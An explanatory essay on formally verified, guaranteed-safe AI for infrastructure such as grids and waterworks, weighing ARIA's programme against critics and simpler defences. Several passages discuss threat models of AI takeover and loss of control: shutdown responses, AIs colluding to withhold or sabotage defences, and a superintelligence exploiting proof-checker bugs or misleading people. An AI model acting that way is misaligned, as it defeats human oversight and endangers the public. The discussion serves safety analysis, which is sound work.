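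ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. Shortly before applications were due to close, its chief technology officer had asked why they didn't just stop. In an interview ARIA published that month, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

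ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications but let existing projects finish. That strand was meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says the pace of progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if anyone can get the same abilities without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely. She made societal resilience the aim and cybersecurity the first application.

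These are reasons to doubt the 2024 plan for ending the danger. They are little evidence of whether a verified controller can run a grid safely, because ARIA changed its plans in response to the speed and availability of AI.

The £18m went to tools. Today's proof software is designed for people, but Ammann wants a shared database in which many AI agents can work at once. An agent could add a theorem only with a proof that passed a checker. Every theorem in the database would then be true, as long as the checker and its axioms were sound.

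For some systems, such as a power grid under the control of a neural network, nobody may be able to write down a proof directly. Agents could instead train a neural certificate, a function whose existence implies the desired property. The classic hand-written version is a Lyapunov function $V$, which resembles the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step:

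$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \quad \text{whenever } V(x_t) > 0$$

Under suitable continuity conditions, a system with such a function returns to the desired state after a small disturbance. As with other certificates, checking $V$ is much easier than finding it.

In this arrangement, people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann says that how much AI agents can help them still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and she leaves open whether the most advanced models will stay steerable until 2030. A checker that rejects false proofs still can't detect a subtly wrong model of a power grid, because it can't compare the model with the real grid.

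### A firewall for old connections

Dalrymple's leading idea for testing the new approach was a verified firewall for infrastructure links, such as the link between a control room and a substation. The US defence research agency DARPA had already shown in its HACMS programme that verified software could be meaningfully secure, and Dalrymple hoped AI would make such software faster and cheaper to produce. He chose information technology partly because people find out sooner whether it works, which matters if AI leaves society little time.

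A firewall also suits the way utilities operate. They often run old code on equipment that they can't switch off for long, so ARIA favours components that they can add at the edge of an existing network. One example in its May 2026 call for proposals shows what a proof might cover. WireGuard is software that creates encrypted tunnels between devices, and its "control plane" would be a program that decides which devices may reach which equipment. Let $A$ be the set of connections that the company's policy permits, and $R$ the set that the program has configured. The central security condition is

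$$R \subseteq A$$

Engineers would prove that the condition holds at the start and that no operation can break it, whether adding a device, replacing a key or withdrawing access. Together, these proofs would show that the condition always holds. A useful network also needs $A \subseteq R$, since a program that connects nobody would still satisfy the security condition.

Suppose a water company gives a contractor's laptop access to one pumping station. The proof means that the program will never give the laptop a route to a second station, and that it will remove the route to the first when the company withdraws permission. A thief who uses the laptop before the company notices can still get into the first station, because the program treats the laptop's identity as genuine. The proof also assumes that the tunnels are secure. It would still be valuable, because an intruder who had taken over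 one machine could not use forgotten permissions to reach others.

### What ARIA has funded since

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) compares the work ahead to the repairs that prevented computer failures at the start of the year 2000. AI can already find software bugs quickly, but that helps attackers about as much as defenders, and defenders also have to install each fix. Proofs could rule out whole classes of bugs at once. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

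As evidence that AI is changing this, Ammann cites a project by the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean. The project used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is unusually easy to state. Ammann acknowledges that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

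The 2026 call offered £20m for three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. By November ARIA had funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22m and was still accepting proposals. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, so their benefits to power and water systems would often be indirect. On the original timetable, the first interim milestone comes in early 2027 and the work ends that November.

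The earlier strands have produced some groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA also funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, which should together produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

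Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the critics Ammann was replying to in 2025, called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. ARIA's programme now has models, tools and well-funded teams, but a verified system operating in a power grid or waterworks would be a much better answer.

### Making an emergency shutdown bearable

Resilience might also help if an AI system were already operating outside anyone's control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes responses that grow with the severity of the incident. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. In a more serious case, governments would shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. In the worst case, they would shut down electricity and factories, which billions of people depend on as well as the AI.

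Leaders may hesitate to give such an order even when it is necessary. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to give it if they know that the harm will be manageable, and so recommends preparing food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and spare power capacity. A simple threshold illustrates the point. Let $L$ be the loss from an uncontrolled AI, $C$ the harm from a shutdown, and $p$ the probability that the threat is real and that the shutdown would stop it. A leader who compares expected losses gives the order when

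$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > C/L$$

If the shutdown would do a fifth as much harm as the AI, the leader needs to be more than 20% confident. If preparations halve the shutdown's harm, the threshold falls to 10%. That could matter a great deal early in an incident, when evidence is weak, but it also means more shutdowns over false alarms.

Gruetzemacher adds that credible preparations could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would be less certain of success. This claim is more speculative. An AI that calculated its chances so carefully might wait, or attack the reserves first.

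Verified controllers would only partly help. They keep the power on during an attack, but this plan requires people to be able to cut the power deliberately and live without it for a while. Gruetzemacher therefore also wants physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure that stay in human hands. Verified AI could even make a shutdown harder if utilities came to rely on the systems that leaders needed to switch off.

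The two-controller design offers a way around this, because operators can turn off the AI and run the equipment on its simple backup. But the water tank's backup keeps the pump on, which would eventually leave the town without water. If a town has to rely on a backup during a shutdown, the backup needs a stronger proof, showing that the tank won't overflow and the town will have water for as long as the AI stays off.

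## The case that protected domains cannot offset general AI elsewhere

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept that proofs can make some software and machinery safer, but they doubt that this would do much about general AI, which can act in settings that nobody knows how to model. A town whose waterworks can run on a simple backup is harder to hurt, but an attacker can try other ways to hurt it.

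### What engineers can model and what is most dangerous

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of rules, while the most serious AI threats arise where nobody has a complete set of rules. To show what proofs can achieve today, Dickson uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They could not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the total risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

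The same arithmetic applies to a society that protects only what engineers can model. If a fifth of the danger passes through those domains, protecting them perfectly still leaves the other four-fifths, even if no attacker changes target. Dickson gives no such figure for AI, but thinks that most or all of the worst threats are too hard to model because they involve complex surroundings, including people. To prove that a chatbot's reply will not misinform anyone, a developer would have to know whether the reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, and how it will affect its readers. It is also unclear how to specify misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Dickson says much the same about dangerous DNA, though Ammann disagrees.

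A precise model also needs data about the starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that an overapproximation does not need complete data, and that a model can often leave out the fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat, and the robot played well enough to beat most people. But she acknowledges that the simplification has no certified limit on its error, so the robot shows that a simplified model can be useful but not that it can provide guarantees.

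Self-driving cars are better evidence for Dickson's argument. No manufacturer has a proof that its cars cannot crash, even though companies have invested heavily in them, lives depend on them, and such a proof would be very valuable.

Dickson accepts that AI is improving at proofs, but expects it to help less with models and specifications. An AI as good as a human expert would add labour to problems on which experts have already spent millions of hours, so Dickson thinks decisive help may come only from superintelligence, which would arrive too late. This step is less convincing, because thousands of extra experts might well speed up the modelling of a water network, even if they could not simulate a human body.

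Omohundro argues in the other direction that a complex system with no proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the flaws. A reply posted under Dickson's essay went further and claimed that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system really has must have a proof. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every situation the axioms allow. Suppose the inflow to the water tank never in fact exceeds 6 cubic metres a minute, but the engineers can only rule out inflows above 11. The tank will never overflow, yet no proof exists, because the axioms also allow a storm that would flood it. Better theorem-proving would not help, because the engineers need to know more about the river.

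### Arguing from easy cases to hard ones

In a 2025 reply to Ammann, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI when arguing that rigorous guarantees are needed. He added that the two claims often come from different people.

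ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) aimed for a demonstration in "at least one narrow domain", while Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controlled general AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) includes both ambitions. In its hopeful scenario, AI trained to write verified software spreads widely, the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear, and governments sign treaties enforced by hardware. One of its suggested projects is a lock that nobody can pick. When a commenter asked how such modest work could be an alternative to pausing AI, Omohundro answered that it was the initial stage, needed to build the more advanced solutions.

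The complaint does not show that either claim is false. It does mean that the importance of controlling superhuman AI does not make a proof about a substation important. Ammann largely avoids this mistake by arguing mainly for safer infrastructure. That is a more limited case, and it has to be weighed against other ways of spending the same money on infrastructure.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts the feasibility claim. He calls it "risible" to say that engineers can build sound overapproximations that are not vacuous, meaning so loose that they rule out nothing useful. An example that Omohundro gave under the 2024 post shows how a correct bound can become useless. Take $f(x) = x - x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats each $x$ as if it could vary separately:

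$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1,\, 1]$$

Splitting the range into ten parts and treating each part separately narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1. With 20 inputs, the same method would have to check $10^{20}$ combinations. Better methods keep track of how the variables are related, but another commenter argued that the computation this requires would grow sharply for large neural networks. Omohundro allowed that bounding such networks might not be fruitful, so he wants to check their outputs instead. The tank shows that a bound can be useful when equipment is simple, so "risible" goes too far, but a power grid with thousands of variables is much harder to bound.

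His other objection, that runtime monitoring would be pointless if advocates believed they had a guarantee, is weaker. The guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model assumes, and the monitor checks whether it does. Still, as one of Ammann's readers pointed out, "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

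Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet on his doubts, and chose the lock because he considered it a compact test of the whole approach. The test involves both a physical device and someone trying to defeat it. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. The terms are in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a lock design with a proof that mechanical picking cannot open it, or if fewer than three copies of the lock exist. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it. He wins if they succeed and loses if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

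The co-author later put the probability of success below 10%, having expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and seen none. The bet breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. As of early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, no verified lock appears to exist, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win.

Winning because nobody tried would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, but stronger evidence against the hope that physical guarantees would follow quickly once AI became good at proofs. Part of the difficulty is deciding what the proof should rule out. One reader asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker could learn nothing by feel, but someone would still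 have to prove that the separation was complete.

### Verified tools, agents and competition

Some advocates want AI to write verified software as an alternative to letting general AI act in the world. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours such software but doubts that it can replace general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using it for those tasks and someone will have to deal with the risks.

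Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a tool easily becomes an agent, an AI that takes actions to reach a goal. A user can ask a tool for a robot's next action in the form of commands the robot accepts. A short program can then send those commands to the robot, return the results to the tool and repeat the request. He says this "trivial for-loop" is the only general difference between a tool and an agent, so a developer who releases a harmless tool in effect releases an agent too.

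Omohundro proposes putting a gatekeeper between the AI and the robot to block unproved commands while letting the loop run. This gatekeeper doesn't constrain other robots, or a loop that sends emails and moves money instead.

Omohundro would apply the rule widely, saying that an AI that cannot supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter replied that this was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes reducing this disadvantage by training a powerful neural network and using it to write verified code instead of deploying it directly. His team's AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark conjectures that more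 intelligent networks will yield a larger share of their knowledge as code.

This rapid progress answers part of the objection. But verifying a program requires a specification, so the results provide little evidence about work such as teaching or negotiating, where nobody can write a complete specification. Another commenter asked Ammann how much valuable work would qualify if the AI handled only problems with provably correct, unique answers. Dalrymple later estimated that at least 88% of today's economy would not qualify.

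Competition matters less for infrastructure. A water company does not need the most capable AI to run its pumps, and a regulator can require proofs from every supplier, so no supplier gains by leaving them out. The argument from competition is strong against replacing general AI with verified tools but weak against installing a verified firewall.

### Attacks that no defender has thought of

A very long list of protected systems might still omit the route that a superhuman AI would choose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. The person will lose, but nobody can predict exactly how without being as good as the program. In their online notes to the book, they say more cautiously that trying to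 counter or contain a superintelligent AI is "a dicey affair". Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such an AI could develop technologies that people today would struggle to imagine.

In an earlier talk with the same title as his 2025 one, Tegmark repeats the point from his paper with Omohundro that no AI can do what is provably impossible. Stockfish, for example, cannot checkmate an opponent if its king is its only remaining piece. But a proof about one part of the world constrains an AI only in that part, so Tegmark's argument is strong only if the proofs cover every route to catastrophe. Verifying pumps and substations would leave many of those routes open.

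Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the Maginot Line to explain how a strong defence can fail. France fortified most of its borders but left gaps where it thought an attack would be slow. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forests. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than the commanders had planned for, and France had no second chance. Yudkowsky is criticising plans to align superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals people want. He does not discuss infrastructure, but the comparison still applies to a country that verifies its power grid and leaves other routes of attack open. However, the French commanders had considered the Ardennes route and misjudged it, so the example is better evidence for the danger of a wrong assumption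 than for the danger of attacks nobody imagined.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, companies build superhuman AI by 2027, and by 2030 humanity either flourishes or dies out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against a biological attack. He wants defenders to put more effort into protecting potential targets ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting down threats.

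Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is preferable where it is possible, but it often isn't. Societies catch murderers because they cannot give everyone enough body armour to make killing impossible. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is similar. The world might cope with misaligned weaker AIs, but the most powerful ones have to be aligned.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues more generally that defence alone cannot protect against some technologies. Buterin objects that people who discuss the hypothesis often assume the only remedy is a dominant power that watches everyone. A powerful AI could take over such a surveillance system and use it to attack. His objection is a good reason to prefer defensive technology to surveillance, but it does not show that adequate defences exist.

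In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that AI would build the defences. If the best AIs were working together against people, they could fail to develop a crucial defence or supply a poor version of it. Tom Davidson suggests asking an AI and a group of human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treating a good idea that the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that such evidence would convince enough people in time.

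Proofs can help with part of this problem, because a checker can reject a false proof from an untrusted AI. But the checker cannot reveal a defence that the AI never proposed. Thane Ruthenis adds that a superintelligence could exploit a bug in the checker, or lead people to misunderstand what its tools did. A short checker leaves little room for bugs, but people can still misunderstand a specification.

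The unknown-routes argument is hard to test, because defenders can add any route to their list once someone names it. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed. The argument also depends on how capable the AI is, and Ammann's proposal excludes AI that could discover new physics. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that even AI of human ability could win if there were enough copies of it. That scenario makes hardening more relevant, because such AIs could start with the same network weaknesses that human attackers exploit.

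### What the critics would do instead

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support hardening but deny that it is enough. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile as AI starts running power plants and water treatment works, but wants researchers to look elsewhere for answers to the worst threats. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal methods to complement testing and experiments. He says that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and institutions. In his view, better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", although it can be part of one.

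Those who worry most about superintelligence focus on the general systems. Kokotajlo wants countries to coordinate the development of general AI through something more like the UN Security Council than a single dominant power. Yudkowsky favours law, as the title of his April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, makes clear. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* describes a stricter version of this remedy, which is to delay superintelligence everywhere until someone can guarantee that it is aligned.

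Omohundro replies that nobody can restrain AI at its source once capable models are freely available. He and Goldhaber point out that any group can publish a model through a file-sharing network, and that a country that pauses may fall behind. He signed an open letter calling for a pause, but thinks the letter did not slow development. One commenter answered that a pause would still be useful for gaining time, even if it were temporary or some countries did not join.

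Omohundro is right about models that are already public, because no treaty can get every copy deleted. His argument is weaker against restrictions on more powerful models that companies haven't released yet, at least while those models need large data centres. Hardening can reduce the damage from models anyone can download, while alignment and restriction matter most for the strongest models.

Restriction also depends on security, because a company cannot keep a dangerous model out of circulation if a hostile state can steal it. One of Ammann's readers argued in 2025 that the leading laboratories were far from able to stop a determined state. Verified software on their servers would not align any models, but it could make the critics' own plan of restriction easier to enforce.

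## The case for protecting infrastructure by simpler or faster means

A water company can defend against attacks without using formal proofs. It can fit mechanical limits that no software controls, repair its software faster, or help its customers cope with a few days without water. Most advocates of these measures don't argue against verified AI, but their proposals compete with it for money and engineers. The measures could also start sooner, because most of the technology already exists.

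### Keeping the worst outcomes out of software's reach

Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory have argued for more than a decade that engineers should redesign digitally controlled infrastructure around the threat of attack. Their approach, cyber-informed engineering, assumes that intruders will sometimes get in and aims to prevent them from doing the worst damage. As Steffenson describes it in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, engineers identify the functions that must not fail, trace exactly how the plant delivers them, and ensure that no digital command can cause the most catastrophic failures.

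Suppose a treatment works has a pressure vessel that would burst at 15 bar. A pump can force in up to 100 litres of water a minute, and software controls both the pump and the outlet. An intruder could shut the outlet and run the pump until the vessel burst. A relief valve prevents this with a spring that holds a disc over a hole. If the spring pushes with force $F$ and the hole has area $A$, the valve opens at pressure

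$$p = \frac{F}{A}$$

With a force of 500 newtons and an area of 5 square centimetres, the valve opens at 10 bar. If it can discharge 120 litres a minute at 11 bar, the pressure stays below 11 bar, because water would leave faster than the pump could supply it.

A relief valve's spring responds directly to pressure, so neither a command nor a false sensor reading can affect it. The water tank's runtime monitor, in contrast, relied on a level sensor, and tampering with that sensor was enough to defeat it.

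Like the proof about the tank, this reasoning depends on assumptions. The valve is too small if the company installs a pump that delivers 150 litres a minute, and useless if it rusts shut. But the assumptions are few, and an inspector can check them without reading code. The valve also protects against less than a good controller would. The intruder can still cut off the town's supply by keeping the outlet shut while the water runs down the drain. The company then has to regain control of an intact plant, which should be much quicker than replacing a burst vessel.

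Steffenson compares ordinary cybersecurity to a treadmill, because attackers and defenders both keep improving, and thinks AI is making it too fast for defenders. As the cost of constant monitoring and repair rises, a one-off redesign becomes cheaper by comparison. This is plausible for a new plant, but Steffenson gives no figures, and rebuilding thousands of old plants would be expensive.

Mechanical limits also work best when the danger is in one place. Suppose two identical power lines supply a city, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and an automatic switch on each line disconnects it above that level to stop it overheating. The city draws 160 megawatts, or 80 on each line. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 160, its switch disconnects it, and the city goes dark. The switches saved the lines, but neither could have detected the danger in advance, because 80 is within the limit.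 If nobody can cut demand quickly enough after a failure, the city is safe only when the flows $P_1$ and $P_2$ satisfy

$$P_1 + P_2 \le 100$$

To follow this rule, a controller has to combine measurements from both lines and decide which local generators to start or which customers to disconnect. A real grid has thousands of lines, so the controller has to be software. A verified controller could protect the city in a way that no spring or fuse can, but in cases like the relief valve, a proof would be a waste of money.

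### What security agencies advise

Official advice on AI also favours simple equipment. In 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies tell owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need.

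Their firmest advice is that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own and that it can invent plausible but false data. They are less concerned about smaller predictive models, some of which already run on equipment controllers to detect faults or balance loads. Companies mostly use language models in their business operations, on data exported from the plant.

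The agencies' voluntary guidance also covers how to connect AI to a plant. The plant should send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route in. Owners should be cautious about AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They should limit such control unless a person is involved, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation.

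The arrangement with a monitor and a backup fits this advice fairly well. An AI may propose pump settings, but the monitor determines whether they are safe to use, and the backup is conventional automation. A company could even have a language model write the monitor's code and proof, as long as a trusted program checked the proof. The requirement for human involvement is harder to meet, because nobody can approve commands that have to take effect within a second. Those commands need either conventional automation or AI with an automatic check.

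### Dependence and shared flaws

Even a well-supervised AI adds another component that can fail. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), by the company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, describes early adopters moving AI from supporting roles to direct control of equipment. Operators of battery, solar and wind farms are discussing AI agents that make decisions, and some have begun to deploy them. Lee asks what would happen if an AI supplier went bankrupt and its product disappeared overnight. He also worries that plants will become so complex that engineers cannot work out why something went wrong, which they must know before restarting safely. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in the second concern, but CISA and its partners also worry about complexity and dependence, and warn that operators who rely on AI may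 lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) connects the problem to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, because small failures combine in ways that no designer foresaw and there is too little slack for anyone to intervene. Jackson points out that companies are now adding unpredictable, fast-acting AI agents to systems where Perrow already expected such accidents.

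The danger grows when many sites use the same product. Suppose each of 100 waterworks has a 1% chance of a control failure in any year. If the failures are independent, there will be one a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 use the same AI, and each year there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw disables it everywhere. The average is still one failure a year, but the failures come 100 at a time, about once a century. This is harder to cope with, because neighbouring towns can send water tankers to one town but not to 100 at once.

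Supporters of verified control can reply that a monitor and a backup limit the damage. With both in place, no tank overflows even if the AI starts issuing dangerous commands at every site or its supplier goes bankrupt. The towns then depend on the AI for cheaper pumping but not for safety, which is an improvement on letting the AI control the pumps directly.

However, the sites may now share a monitor. Verification takes a lot of work, so utilities have a strong reason to buy one verified component and use it everywhere. If its world model sets the worst-case inflow too low, every copy has the same mistake despite its valid proof, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it at every site. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the assumptions separately at each site and by adding protection that works differently, such as a spillway.

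Switching to the backups can also strain the grid. If 100 waterworks switch within the same minute and each backup turns on a 200-kilowatt pump, the grid has to supply up to 20 megawatts more, possibly during the same emergency. A proof about one tank can't rule that out. Operators would also still need regular drills in running the plant by hand, because an automatic backup doesn't keep them in practice.

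### Finding and repairing flaws faster

Another way to harden infrastructure is to give defenders the strongest general AI so they can repair existing software before attackers exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a large-scale attempt to do this. The company launched the project in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly without stronger safeguards.

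By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

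Repairs came much more slowly. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. Anthropic had already addressed part of this criticism, saying that many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure.

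The gap remained after that period. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported the company's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record and counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Later that month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The two counts seem to cover different sets of findings, but even in the more favourable one, seven in eight vulnerabilities had no confirmed patch.

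These figures make the approach look worse than it is, because open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and companies can repair their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used another of Anthropic's tools to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic, so most of the unrepaired flaws may never lead to a break-in. Still, Anthropic acknowledged in October that the project had not reduced cyber risk enough. It announced a programme to send engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

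### When the repair causes the outage

A patch protects a power station only after someone installs it, and installation has its own risks. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that as Chicago's chief information officer he let patches "bake in", which meant waiting for other organisations to discover whether the patches broke anything. He thinks waiting is now too risky for defenders. In autumn 2026, AI helped find flaws in PHP, a language that runs many of the world's websites, and attackers were exploiting them within days. Attackers also use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so publishing a patch can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

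AI-assisted attacks can change when a utility should install a patch, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a new patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage if the utility installs it immediately, but only 0.5% after two weeks of testing by others. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of getting in on each day of waiting, the total risk of waiting is about 1.9%, so the timing makes little difference. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance to 0.5%, the total rises to about 7%, and the utility should install the patch immediately. But installing 50 such patches a year immediately would give the utility a 64% chance of causing at least one outage, compared with 22% if it could safely wait two weeks each time.

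In November 2026, outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) drew attention to this problem. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that the rush could cause other glitches. The evidence that it caused these outages is thin. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patches for flaws in PHP had left some NSA systems unable to restart, but the NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The government and the companies found no sign of an attack. The outages are better evidence that any change to a live system is risky.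 AI is greatly increasing the number of changes, and Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities that month.

Verification could make this trade-off less painful. Let $f$ be the old program, $g$ the patched one, and $B$ the set of inputs that trigger the flaw. Engineers could try to prove that the patch changes nothing else:

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \notin B$$

They would also need to prove that $g$ handles the inputs in $B$ safely. With both proofs, a utility would have much less reason to wait. The Hacker News points out that patches written by AI can introduce new security risks. A checker could reject many of the risky patches before anyone installed them. But the engineers would have to define $B$ correctly, and the proofs would cover only the program, not problems such as a server failing to restart because of an old configuration file. A verified firewall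 in front of the equipment might help more, by blocking attacks while the utility tests the patch.

AI can also help defenders respond to an attack in progress. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes AI that learns how a power grid normally behaves, flags anything unusual, and contains the threat before operators notice it. Banks already use similar systems to stop fraudulent payments. For a grid, false alarms could be a serious problem because real attacks are rare. If a detector examines 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 3,650 false alarms a year, when there may be only one real attack. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns.

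A runtime monitor would catch some attacks that a detector misses. An attacker who raised the tank's level slowly enough to look normal would still trigger the monitor at the limit, provided that the sensor was accurate. But a detector might flag an unusual login from abroad, which a model of water and pumps leaves out. A utility would have good reason to use both if it could afford them.

### Preparing society as a whole

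Some attacks will succeed whatever the utility installs. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay based on a 2024 paper by Bernardi and colleagues, divides society's options into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, for example through laws and visible enforcement. Defence stops an attempted attack from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. For a waterworks, the threat of prosecution is a form of avoidance. Relief valves, patches and verified controllers are defences, and emergency tankers and compensation are remedies.

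The essay argues against relying entirely on safeguards inside AI models because powerful models are becoming cheaper to build, users can remove or bypass safeguards, and the same abilities often serve both good and bad purposes. Its main precedent is road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, as societies introduced seatbelts, crumple zones and speed limits.

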